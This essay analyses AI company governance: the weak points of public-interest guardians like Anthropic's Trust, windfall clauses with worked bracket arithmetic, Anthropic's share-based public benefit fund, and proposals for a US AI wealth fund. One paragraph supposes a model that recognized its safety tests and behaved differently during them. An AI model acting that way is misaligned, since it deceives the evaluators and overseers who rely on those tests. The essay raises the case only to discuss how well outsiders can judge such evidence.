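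### Power that doesn't come from votes

Weiss thinks legal powers are only part of what decides these disputes. A startup needs money, computing power and people with rare knowledge, and whoever supplies them can pressure its directors, whatever its charter provides. Even a guardian who wants what is best for the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. A bankrupt company can't protect the public, and its customers and researchers may go to a less careful rival.

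In 2023, OpenAI's directors could ignore the investors' wishes, since no investor had a vote, but they couldn't run an AI company with almost no staff. Anthropic's Trust could face similar pressure from suppliers. A trustee who wants the board to hold back a model has to consider that Google could delay its financing and SpaceX could withdraw its computers, though neither company has a vote. Anthropic has enough cash to do without Google's money for now, but it might not find another data center within SpaceX's 90-day notice period.

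It is harder to predict how employees would use their power. Many people joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might support a trustee who wanted to slow down. But they also own shares. An employee voting on the designated director might have $5 million of Anthropic stock, and a decision that cut the share price by a third would be a large loss for them. The Class E shares themselves pay nothing, but their holders can still have a financial interest in the vote.

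Guardians have some informal power. If all of Anthropic's trustees resigned and said publicly that the company had become reckless, customers, regulators and staff would notice. This may be the trustees' most useful threat, because no charter amendment can take it away. But they could use it only once, and afterwards they would have no say in what the company did.

### What outsiders don't know

A company may release a dangerous model because its managers want the money, or because they fail to see the danger. Weiss calls these a conflict problem and a competence problem. Replacing founders with disinterested outsiders helps with the conflict problem but may make the competence problem worse, because the outsiders usually know less about the technology.

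Suppose Tern's engineers report that a new model passed its safety tests, but one of them thinks the model recognized the tests and behaved differently during them. A founder who built the system may know which colleague to believe. The panel's directors have no financial stake, which makes them honest judges, but they have read a summary written by managers and can't fully understand the evidence. They may block a harmless model because they are nervous or approve a dangerous one because they are trusting.

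Anthropic's trustees choose directors rather than make decisions about models themselves. Narasimhan and Liddell, both Trust appointees, make up the board's safety and risk committee. They know a great deal about running large organizations, and Narasimhan's industry has long experience of testing dangerous products before selling them, but they depend on Anthropic's staff to explain what the models can do. According to loops, the charter requires Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives the trustees time to ask questions.

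Weiss's objection is serious, but it is also the easiest to address. A computer scientist chairs OpenAI's safety committee, which has delayed models by asking for more data. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If the evaluators reported to the Trust as well as to management, the trustees would have a source of information that the founders didn't control. Weiss recommends that policymakers look at how power really works in each company before they rely on a structure like this. They could sensibly start by looking at who gives the guardians their information.

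### Guarding safety and sharing money

Even a perfect safety guardian might do little to share the gains from AI. The Trust's shares carry no claim on profits, so electing four directors doesn't redirect any profit from Anthropic's investors to anyone else. If the Trust prevented every dangerous release for the next twenty years, the public would benefit from the avoided accidents, which could be worth more than any payout, but Amazon's 14.6% stake would still entitle it to 14.6% of the profits.

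Directors whom guardians appoint can choose to influence that division. A board sets prices and approves donations, and the directors of a PBC may consider the interests of people who own no shares. But Anthropic has organized its guardian, the Trust, around the responsible development of AI, and nobody on the Trust is specifically responsible for checking how much of the value reaches the public. *Anthropic Founders To Keep 50.1% Voting Control After IPO* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the shares Anthropic has set aside for public benefit are in a separate fund. OpenAI's Foundation is unusual in having both power over the board and a large claim on profits.

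Guardians may be better suited to protecting a payment than to protecting safety. An accountant can usually establish whether a company has paid out the 10% of profits it promised, whereas experts can disagree for months about whether a model is dangerous. Tern could give its panel only a veto over changes to such a promise. The panel wouldn't need to understand the technology, and it couldn't dismiss the chief executive or stop a release, so the engineers would have little reason to walk out. Investors would know about the promise before they bought shares and could pay less for them. They might still press the panel to give way if profits became enormous, because the promise would then cost them far more than they expected.

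## Can a company bind itself in advance to share a windfall?

A panel like Tern's can protect a promise only if Tern has made one, and that may be easiest years before there is any money to share. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies commit early to donating part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits larger than any company could earn without an AI breakthrough that transformed the economy. Unlike OpenAI's cap, a *windfall clause* takes a rising share of the company's yearly profit and always leaves some for the owners. The money would benefit people in general, especially those AI had harmed, such as workers who lost their jobs to it.

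### Why an early promise is cheap

In the authors' example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. Under the rates they propose, it would then owe $488 billion a year (all these figures are in 2010 dollars). Let *p* be the chance of the windfall, *A* the yearly payment, *r* the yearly return that investors demand and *t* the number of years until the payments start. The promise then costs today about

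*p* × (*A*/*r*)/(1 + *r*)ᵗ.

Here *A*/*r* is the sum that would yield *A* every year forever, and dividing by (1 + *r*)ᵗ allows for what the money could earn in the meantime. O'Keefe and colleagues put the cost at $649 million, using an *r* of about 10%. At exactly 10%, the cost would be roughly $1 billion. Either sum is small for a promise to give away hundreds of billions a year. The drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave the equivalent of $414 million in cash that year.

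A low expected cost also makes the promise easier to defend in court, because American judges assess a company's decision by what its directors could have known at the time. The paper compares the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at only $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay at such a small company, but the options were a reasonable bet in 2005.

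The promise would cost much more today. If the yearly payment stays the same, but the windfall has a 10% chance of happening and would start in ten years, the cost rises to about $188 billion. In both cases the company gives up just under a tenth of the profits it hopes for. But few investors in 2019 were paying for the chance of such profits, whereas people who bought Anthropic shares at $83 presumably were. Directors who signed a windfall clause now would be giving away something with a market price. A PBC's directors could probably still justify that, but the directors of an ordinary corporation would find it harder than in 2019.

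### What a company would owe

Like an income tax, the clause applies each rate only to the profit inside its bracket. The brackets depend on the size of the world economy. The table uses the illustrative rates of O'Keefe and colleagues and assumes world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly the current figure.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate on profit in this bracket |
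| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose Tern grows until its profit is $500 billion a year. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the other $380 billion, so it pays $3.8 billion, or less than 1% of its profit. If its profit is $3 trillion, it owes $10.8 billion on the portion between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, and $360 billion, or 20%, on the remaining $1.8 trillion. The total is $370.8 billion, almost 100 times what it paid when its profit was one-sixth as large. That is 12.4% of its profit, or about $45 for every person alive.

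The 1% rate is meant to test the commitment early, not to raise much money. By paying a few billion dollars as its profits grow, a company shows that it still intends to keep its promise, and everyone can find out whether the arrangements work before hundreds of billions depend on them. The rates are also meant to ensure that owners always gain from earning more. Even at the top rate they keep half of each extra dollar, while an investor who has reached a cap keeps none.

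Tying the brackets to world output keeps inflation and ordinary growth from turning a normal profit into a windfall. But if AI tripled world output to $360 trillion, Tern would owe only $26.4 billion on the same $3 trillion. That seems fair if the growth reached most people, but much less so if it went to a few companies. The clause also takes very little from a windfall that several companies share. Ten companies earning $1 trillion each would together owe $88 billion, while one company earning $10 trillion would owe $1.77 trillion.

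### How a company might get out of it

O'Keefe and colleagues want the promise to be legally binding, but they leave most of the work on monitoring and enforcing it for later. An announcement wouldn't be enough, because courts don't reliably enforce a bare promise to make a gift. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Distributor", a body that would receive the money and look for the projects that improve people's lives most. Tern could sign a contract that let the Distributor inspect its accounts, sue for unpaid money and hold any later buyer of Tern to the same terms. It could also write the obligation into its charter, so that new shareholders would know about it before they invested.

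Even with a good contract, profit is an unreliable basis for a promise to share a windfall. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Japanese news report *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Mowshowitz attributes the loss to notes that Anthropic had to revalue as its shares became more valuable, and he puts its cash flow for the same months at plus $3.9 billion. A windfall clause based on net profit would have counted the company's success as a loss.

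A company could also lower its payment on purpose, for example by overpaying a related company abroad for chips or by breaking itself up. If Tern divided its $3 trillion profit equally among three separate companies, they would together owe $26.4 billion instead of $370.8 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about such tricks and think careful drafting could prevent some of them. A contract might, for instance, add together the profits of all companies with the same owners. But O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause alone probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks its word.

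A company that signs might also lose to a rival that doesn't. The proposed rates are meant to keep signatories competitive, and they help, because Tern would pay nothing while it was still racing to build the technology and very little until its profit passed 1% of world output. After that, though, a rival with the same $3 trillion profit could spend $370.8 billion more than Tern every year on computers and research. Investors might also pay less for Tern's shares from the start. Tern could sign a promise that takes effect only when its main rivals sign too, but then any one of them could block the plan by refusing.

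The company and the Distributor could also renegotiate the clause, a possibility O'Keefe and colleagues don't discuss. OpenAI's nonprofit traded its claim under the cap for shares in this way. Suppose Tern expects its first trillion-dollar profit and offers the Distributor $50 billion in cash to cancel the clause. After waiting twenty years for any money, the Distributor may be tempted to accept, particularly if Tern's managers helped choose its directors. Requiring court approval for any change would make such a deal harder, though a court might well approve it if both sides wanted it.

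If the clause paid out, whoever ran the Distributor would be extremely powerful. With $370.8 billion a year, they could spend more than rich governments now spend on foreign aid. O'Keefe and colleagues want them to use the money effectively, answer for their decisions and have the public's trust, while keeping AI developers comfortable enough to sign. These aims conflict, because developers will probably be most comfortable with a Distributor they can influence. Seger and colleagues suggest the Distributor might make grants, build infrastructure or pass money to governments. Giving the money to elected governments would reduce the Distributor's power, but it would raise the question of why those governments shouldn't simply tax the company.

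*The Windfall Clause* accepts that taxation might be better overall, and suggests that a clause could excuse a company from paying once its taxes and donations together passed a reasonable limit. It argues for the clause because it needs the consent of one company rather than a political majority, and because it could pay people in countries where the company owes little or no tax. These are good reasons to try a windfall clause while a tax is politically impossible, but they do little to justify choosing one over a tax if a legislature is ready to act.

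### Anthropic's promise of shares

Anthropic has promised shares instead of profits, through the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the fund on October 18, 2026. The fund has already received 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add up to 2% more each time the company's value rises by 50%. As with a windfall clause, the public's portion can grow with the company's success, but it could start to grow after a few good years on the stock market, long before AI had transformed the economy. Anthropic contrasts this arrangement with the growing share awards that technology companies often give their executives.

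The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic mentions AI's possible effect on jobs, a problem for which it has already committed $200 million, and says "bolder approaches may be needed". Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, points out that Anthropic hasn't said whether workers hurt by AI would receive payments.

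In its announcement, Anthropic promised the extra 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". If each step were half the starting value, tenfold growth would contain 18 steps, and the fund could receive 36% on top of its first 5%. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes a much stricter rule from the prospectus, under which each milestone is 50% above the one before, starting from the IPO price. The *n*th milestone is therefore $83 × 1.5ⁿ.

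| Milestone | Share price | Sum of the percentages | Fund's largest possible stake after dilution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $83.00 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 1 | $124.50 | 7% | 6.9% |
| 2 | $186.75 | 9% | 8.7% |
| 3 | $280.13 | 11% | 10.5% |
| 4 | $420.19 | 13% | 12.2% |
| 5 | $630.28 | 15% | 14.0% |

At ten times the IPO price, or $830, Anthropic would have passed five milestones, with the next at $945. The fund's stake would have grown from 5% to 14.0%, provided that the fund had sold nothing and Anthropic had issued no other shares. Adding up the percentages gives a slightly higher figure, 15%, because it ignores how each batch of new shares slightly dilutes the shares the fund already holds. If the fund owns a fraction *f* before a milestone, it owns (*f* + 0.02)/1.02 afterward. In a company worth $15 trillion, the 14.0% stake would be worth about $2.1 trillion.

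The 5% is based on the number of shares on June 30, though, and Anthropic sold about 1.4 billion new ones in November. The fund's stake is now probably closer to 4.5%, so five full steps would bring it to about 13.5%. The milestones also depend on the share price rather than the value of the whole company. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable but had a third more shares, each share would be worth only 7.5 times as much, just short of the fifth milestone.

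A step requires a sustained rise in the share price. According to 日本時事新聞, the shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their average over the last ten days must also be above it. Zinner gives a closing price of $88.91 for November 20, which is some way below even the first milestone.

Even when the price passes a milestone, the board can decide to add nothing, so tenfold growth could leave the fund with 14% of Anthropic or with less than 5%. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant, by contrast, is a contract with a separate charity and doesn't depend on the goodwill of OpenAI's board.

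### Why it matters that Anthropic owns the fund

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic says it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so it could move between kinds of giving. It also says the fund's shares will never pay for lobbying or political donations, although Token Runner notes that the prospectus it read doesn't repeat this pledge.

The public gains something from the fund's shares, and the other shareholders give something up, only when the fund donates the shares or sells them and spends the proceeds. Until then, the shares belong to Anthropic's own subsidiary. Anthropic doesn't count them as outstanding in its accounts, and any dividend paid on them would stay inside the Anthropic group. The shares have no general vote while the fund holds them, but Anthropic says in its prospectus that such shares generally gain one when an unrelated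 owner receives them. A charity that received a large block could therefore vote it, though the founders would still have their 50.1%.

Outsiders also have no obvious right to the shares while Anthropic owns the fund. The fund isn't a charity, so attorneys general can't protect its assets the way they can protect the OpenAI Foundation's. If Anthropic failed, its creditors could probably claim the fund along with its other assets, and some of those claims could be very large, since the company has $900.9 billion of commitments. Unless the fund's rules prevent it, a future board might also spend the fund on Anthropic's own research, having decided that this was the best way to benefit the public. Anthropic has promised to publish more about those rules in the coming months.

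For now, Anthropic's board decides who receives money from the fund. Once the board has approved a governance structure, four managers will take over, according to 日本時事新聞. They are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, their fellow co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Shah also runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on health care in poorer countries and is the sort of organization the fund might want to support. His holding both roles is not improper, but the managers will need a rule for grants to organizations that one of them runs.

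The Trust can elect a majority of the board, which gives it some indirect influence over the fund's gifts today. It may have less after the change, when three of the four people in charge will be founders. The founders know the company well and have thought about giving money away for longer than most executives. But they would face an awkward decision if asked to fund research that embarrassed Anthropic or a campaign for stricter AI laws.

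It is also unclear whether stockholders approved the gift. The announcement made the first 5% "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later Anthropic reported in a filing that it had contributed the shares, but Token Runner found no mention of a vote there. Stockholders may well have approved the gift, since a private company can often get written consent from its main shareholders within days. If they did, investors such as Amazon and Google may have knowingly agreed to give up part of their claim, and shareholders from that time would find it hard to challenge the gift in court. If they didn't, the first 5% is less secure than the announcement implied.

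People who bought shares in the IPO have less reason to complain, because Anthropic had told them about the fund and its possible growth. But they may not get a say in the later steps, which the published terms leave to the board. Some future shareholder will probably object when a step first costs other owners tens of billions of dollars. Even at the first milestone, 2% of Anthropic would be worth more than $40 billion.

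### How much of the rest is binding?

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, including donations by founders and employees, but it doesn't say how much comes from each. The seven founders own about 1.8% of the company each, so 80% of their holdings would be about 10% of Anthropic, or half of the 20%. According to 日本時事新聞, the final prospectus describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders made these pledges when the company was young and may well keep them, but nobody could force them to.

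The company already bears the cost of its matching program for employees, which was $541 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about 6% of operating expenses in that period. About half the staff take part, and Olson reports that Anthropic gave three shares for every one that early employees donated. These gifts are in some ways a better example of a binding promise than the fund is, because once the shares belong to an outside charity, neither the employee nor the company can take them back.

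### Promising profits or promising shares

A windfall clause pays much more than a small shareholding if profits become enormous, and much less if they don't. The table compares the two for a single year, again assuming world output of $120 trillion. The last two columns show the fund's part of the profit, which it might receive as a dividend or, if the company reinvests the money, through a higher share price.

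| Yearly profit | Windfall clause | 5% stake | 14% stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | Nothing | $5 billion | $14 billion |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | $25 billion | $70 billion |
| $3 trillion | $370.8 billion | $150 billion | $420 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1.77 trillion | $500 billion | $1.4 trillion |

A 5% stake would give the public more than the clause until profit reached about $1.5 trillion a year, and a 14% stake would do so until about $3.8 trillion. The shares could also provide money sooner, because a fund can sell a few next year, while a windfall clause might pay nothing for decades.

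A shareholder is also harder to cheat than a Distributor. Tern's investors gain if its founders hide profit from a Distributor, but to hide it from a public fund that owns ordinary shares, the founders would have to hide it from those investors too, who can afford good lawyers. Shares also have drawbacks. Every time Tern sells new shares, it dilutes the fund's stake, which wouldn't happen to a Distributor's 20% rate. And a fund that sells its shares gives up their later growth, while a Distributor that spends this year's payment is still entitled to next year's.

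A company could reasonably give shares to an independent owner now and also add a windfall clause for profits above 1% of world output. In Anthropic's case, moving the existing shares out of its own subsidiary and making the 2% steps automatic would probably achieve more. Shareholders would lose nothing extra if the board was going to add the full 2% every time and the fund was going to give everything away, but Anthropic could no longer change its plans.

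## Should a public fund own part of the AI companies?

A *public wealth fund*, also called a sovereign wealth fund, holds shares or other assets on behalf of a country's citizens and answers to their government. Anthropic still owns the fund that holds its 5% gift to the public. During 2026, OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump each spoke in favor of giving Americans a stake in AI companies. The stakes they favored were very different, and Congress has not created a fund for any of them.

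### Three American proposals

OpenAI's 2026 plan, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", a stake in the growth that AI produces (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). According to Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026), the US government was discussing a stake in OpenAI in early June, but the two sides had not settled the details. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a version in which OpenAI would donate the shares and Anthropic would stay out.

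A month later, Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company donate a 5% stake, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). If every company gives the same percentage, none falls behind its rivals. But a plan that needs every company's agreement can fail if one refuses, and Anthropic later put its own 5% into a fund that it controls. OpenAI may also have become less enthusiastic. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) mentions a *Washington Sun* report that Altman privately rejected a government stake. Neither OpenAI nor the government has announced a deal.

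Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, wants the public to own a 50% stake in the AI companies. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. He argues that companies built AI out of humanity's books, songs, computer code and conversations, so the public should share the wealth. He also wants the public to have votes, so that people can "prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives". His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could begin by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

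The bill covers any company with more than $200 million in yearly sales from large AI models, AI data centers, the chips inside them or advanced robots. It would apply to the chipmaker Nvidia as well as OpenAI. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off the AI part, which would be hard for Alphabet, whose search engine now relies on AI.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would have seven commissioners manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and House, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would put as many representatives as possible on each company's board. Those representatives could favor workers, public safety, competition and the environment even at the shareholders' expense. This would go well beyond a public benefit corporation's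 duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public's, because nobody could sue the representatives for putting the public first.

Trump has talked about public ownership of AI companies but has not made a proposal. In February 2025 he ordered two departments to plan a sovereign wealth fund, without mentioning AI. In June 2026 he said that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become "a partner" in the companies. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump supports such a stake, according to Tom's Hardware. When *TIME* asked Trump about it in October, he said "I might", and in late November he told the *New York Post* that he had thought about asking for part of Nvidia. In *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*, Faisal (2026) writes that Trump had not yet raised the idea with Nvidia.

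| | OpenAI | Sanders | Trump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public's stake | 5% of each leading company | 50% of each large AI company | No figure |
| How the fund gets it | Gift | Tax paid in new shares | Perhaps deals like the one with Intel |
| Votes | Not announced | Half of every share class | Not announced |
| Position in early December 2026 | No deal | No vote in either chamber | No formal plan |

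According to BillTrack50, Sanders's bill has one sponsor and has had no recorded action since the day he introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders would have to introduce it again.

### What each person would get

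The United States has about 340 million people. A 5% stake in a company worth $1.2 trillion is worth $60 billion, or about $176 each. If the fund pays out 4% of its value every year, each person receives about $7. In general, a fund that owns a fraction *f* of companies worth *V* and pays out a fraction *p* each year gives each person

*p* × *f* × *V* / 340 million.

| Fund's holding | Value | Per person | Yearly payment at 4% | Yearly payment at 5% |
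| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of one company worth $1.2 trillion | $60 billion | $176 | $7 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic, together worth $2.75 trillion | $137.5 billion | $404 | $16 | $20 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,059 | $82 | $103 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $824 | $1,029 |

The 5% gift would be a large donation, but split among all Americans it wouldn't replace anyone's wages. For 5% of a single company to pay every American $1,000 a year at a 4% payout, the company would have to be worth $170 trillion, which is more than the world now produces in a year. A small stake could still do a lot for a small group. The $2.4 billion a year comes to only $7 per American, but it would provide $24,000 each for 100,000 people who had lost their jobs.

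The arithmetic behind Sanders's $1,000 is correct, but it isn't clear where the cash would come from. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and would rely on dividends, the cash companies pay to shareholders. The fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total for the fund to collect $350 billion. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, which is less than it owes its suppliers over the next 12 months. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit.

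Cameron points out that a 5% dividend is about ten times what technology companies usually pay. At a more typical 0.5%, the $7 trillion fund would collect $35 billion, or $103 a person. He concludes that the government can't keep selling shares to fund its spending and also keep its votes. This seems right for ordinary shares, although a fund that held several share classes could sell the non-voting ones first. The bill also leaves room for sales, since it provides only that no payout may *require* one. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year and received no new shares, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% after ten years, though the smaller stake could still be worth more than the original if the companies grew quickly.

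### How a government could get the shares

OpenAI's directors could give shares away, but they would have to justify the gift to the other shareholders. That is easier at a public benefit corporation like OpenAI or Anthropic than at an ordinary corporation, and easier still if shareholders approve the gift first. The directors' best legal argument might be that the gift would earn enough goodwill from the government to pay for itself. If regulation threatened to cut a company's value by 10%, and giving away 5% of the shares removed the threat, the shareholders would be better off. But the public would be getting the shares in exchange for dropping the regulation, which would be a poor bargain.

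In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Ethan Zuckerman, who writes about technology and society, worries that a fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

A government can also buy shares, and since November the US government has been able to buy Anthropic's on the stock exchange. It would owe willing sellers only the price, but Congress would have to provide the money, and the United States already spends more than it collects. Zuckerman notes that economists on the left and the right have warned that a fund would therefore add to the debt. Suppose the government borrows $60 billion at 4% and the shares return 7% a year. The public gains the difference, $1.8 billion a year, or about $5 per person. If the shares instead lose half their value, taxpayers lose $30 billion and still owe the interest.

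The government can also ask for shares in return for help. The US government got its stake in the chipmaker Intel partly in exchange for grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The main legal question is whether Congress allowed an agency to demand shares for that money. The leading AI developers depend less on federal grants than Intel does, so the government would need something else to trade, such as contracts or permits. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to sell the chips there. A permit should depend on whether the sale is safe, which is hard to judge fairly while negotiating a price for the permit.

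Finally, Congress could impose a tax that companies pay in new shares, as Sanders proposes. Before its data center sale, Tern has 100 founders' shares and 900 ordinary ones. The bill requires the same mix of classes, so Tern would have to issue another 100 founders' shares and 900 ordinary ones to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but their percentages would halve. The founders would drop from 52.6% of the votes to 26.3%, and the fund would have exactly 50%, enough to block any decision that needs a majority. It is harder to see how the rule would work at Anthropic, where one special share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, because a second such share issued to the fund couldn't also carry a majority.

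### Would the government have to pay compensation?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Ordinary taxes don't count as taking property in this sense, which may be one reason Sanders wrote his plan as a tax. But people normally pay taxes in money, and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation to raisin growers whom it had ordered to hand over part of their crop.

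Shareholders would say their stakes are like the raisins. The government could answer that it had taken nothing from them, since the company would create new shares and they would keep all their old ones. They would reply that losing half their claim on the company costs them the same whether the government takes existing shares or receives new ones. The shareholders seem to have the stronger economic argument, but courts give Congress wide freedom over taxes, and no earlier tax closely resembles this one.

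The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few dozen companies. Taxes on property are generally direct, while taxes on an activity are not. The bill therefore describes its tax as an excise on "AI activity", but a court might ignore that label and treat the tax as direct, because the amount owed depends on the company's ownership rather than on how much AI work it does.

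If a court ordered full compensation, the fund would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. The tax would become a purchase made with borrowed money. At the borrowing cost and return assumed above, each American would gain about $618 a year instead of $1,029, and would bear the risk of a crash.

A company might also try to leave the country. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI work abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters on paper if its managers stayed in the United States or its shareholders stayed mostly the same. But it couldn't do much about founders who started their next company abroad.

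### The cost of never being diluted

In earlier public stakes, the public's percentage fell each time a company sold new shares. Sanders's bill would prevent this by requiring a company to give the fund one new share for every share it issues to anyone else, including employees. The fund would stay at 50% permanently without paying for the new shares.

Suppose Tern is worth $1 billion after the first tax, and the fund and private shareholders each own $500 million of it. Tern then sells $100 million of new shares to build a data center worth exactly what it cost.

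| | Before the sale | After the sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fund | $500 million | $550 million |
| New investors | None | $100 million |
| Earlier private shareholders | $500 million | $450 million |
| Whole company | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |

The earlier shareholders lose $50 million, or half of the money raised. They avoid a loss only if the data center is worth at least $200 million, twice its cost. A data center that cost $100 million and was worth $150 million would be a good investment for Tern as a whole, but its private shareholders would lose $25 million and would probably vote against it. Under this rule, Anthropic's November share sales, which brought in about $117 billion after fees, would have cost its other private shareholders about $58 billion.

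Companies could avoid the rule by borrowing, though that would be riskier for them. Congress could instead let the fund's percentage shrink, or have the fund buy its new shares with its dividends. The fund would then grow more slowly, but private investors would be more willing to finance the industry the fund depends on.

### What Alaska, Norway and Intel show

Sanders cites existing funds as proof that the idea works. Alaska created its Permanent Fund 50 years ago from oil revenue, and the fund now holds more than $89 billion, according to a summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That is about $120,000 for each Alaskan. People like getting the fund's yearly dividend but can't plan around the amount, which was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

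Norway's fund, which dates from 1990, holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Sanders's fund would own half of a very large industry but hold only about a nineteenth as much per person, because the United States has far more people.

Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, sees a more basic difference in ownership, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Alaska and Norway invested money from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas an American AI fund would start by taking or buying someone else's property. Sanders would reply that the public already owns the resource because it created the data.

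Norway also uses its fund to depend less on one industry, by turning oil money into shares in thousands of companies around the world. The fund invests only abroad, so Norwegian regulators seldom supervise the companies it owns. An AI fund would instead tie public money to one industry and own shares in companies that its own government regulates. If it could sell its AI shares and buy others, it would gradually become more like Norway's, but it would lose the votes that Sanders wants as it sold those shares.

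The closest American precedent is Intel, in which the federal government acquired a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion in August 2025. By July 2026 the stake was worth five times as much, according to Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). That is about $44.5 billion, or $131 per US resident. Wilkins and Tucker defend public shareholding but regret that the administration acquired the stake with so little public debate.

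Intel's directors apparently felt they had little choice. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes board papers made public by a shareholder lawsuit. A government lawyer told Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also included advice that the directors consider the benefits of having "a friend in this administration", including help with customers.

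These papers make the profit harder to interpret. Intel's shares may have risen because its business improved, or because investors expected the government to send it customers. In the second case, some of the public's gain would have come at the expense of Intel's competitors, whom the government is supposed to treat fairly. One good year for one stock also can't show that governments choose companies well. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026) shows roughly how many other stakes that judgment would have to include.

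### Who has a claim on AI?

In *Collective ownership of AI* (2024), the political theorist Markus Furendal examines the idea that AI belongs partly to everyone because everyone helped to make it. He starts with artists. Image generators could imitate the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, who had put many carefully described pictures online. A company could pay Rutkowski for a license, so his case doesn't seem to require any change in who owns AI.

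Licenses work badly for everybody else. One person's clicks and comments are worth almost nothing until a company combines them with millions of other people's. Furendal notes that services for selling personal data typically earn their users only $5 to $15 a month. People also could not have agreed to a fair price in advance. Programmers began answering one another's questions on Stack Overflow in 2008, long before they could have known that the website would sell their answers to AI developers.

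Furendal therefore suggests treating the data as a commons, like land that a village shares. When someone fences off common land, the others lose something and deserve compensation. Thomas Paine made this argument in the 1790s and proposed paying everyone a sum at age 21.

One objection is that a company that copies a website doesn't stop the next company from copying it too. Furendal illustrates this objection by comparing data to a stream. A company that builds a power plant on the stream owns the electricity, but the water flows on for others. He answers that the first companies got uniquely good data, because AI-written text is now filling the internet and may spoil it for later training. That answer looks weaker than it did in 2024, because models have improved enormously since then despite the AI-written text. But the public's claim doesn't depend on that answer, because the public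 could fairly claim some payment for a valuable contribution even if nobody had used it up.

He concedes that the argument shows only that companies owe compensation, which a government could collect through taxes. The argument also doesn't explain why only Americans should be compensated, since people all over the world wrote the books and websites. If everyone in the world shared Sanders's $7 trillion equally, each person's share would be worth about $850 and pay $43 a year.

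The democratic argument for public ownership is about control as well as money. If people should have a say in laws because they must live with them, perhaps they should also have a say in decisions by AI companies that could change their work and politics. Furendal acknowledges that voters can elect governments to regulate the companies, but he worries that very rich companies can lobby against regulation or threaten to move their jobs elsewhere. These tactics could defeat taxes and safety laws alike, so he thinks the public may need to own part of the companies.

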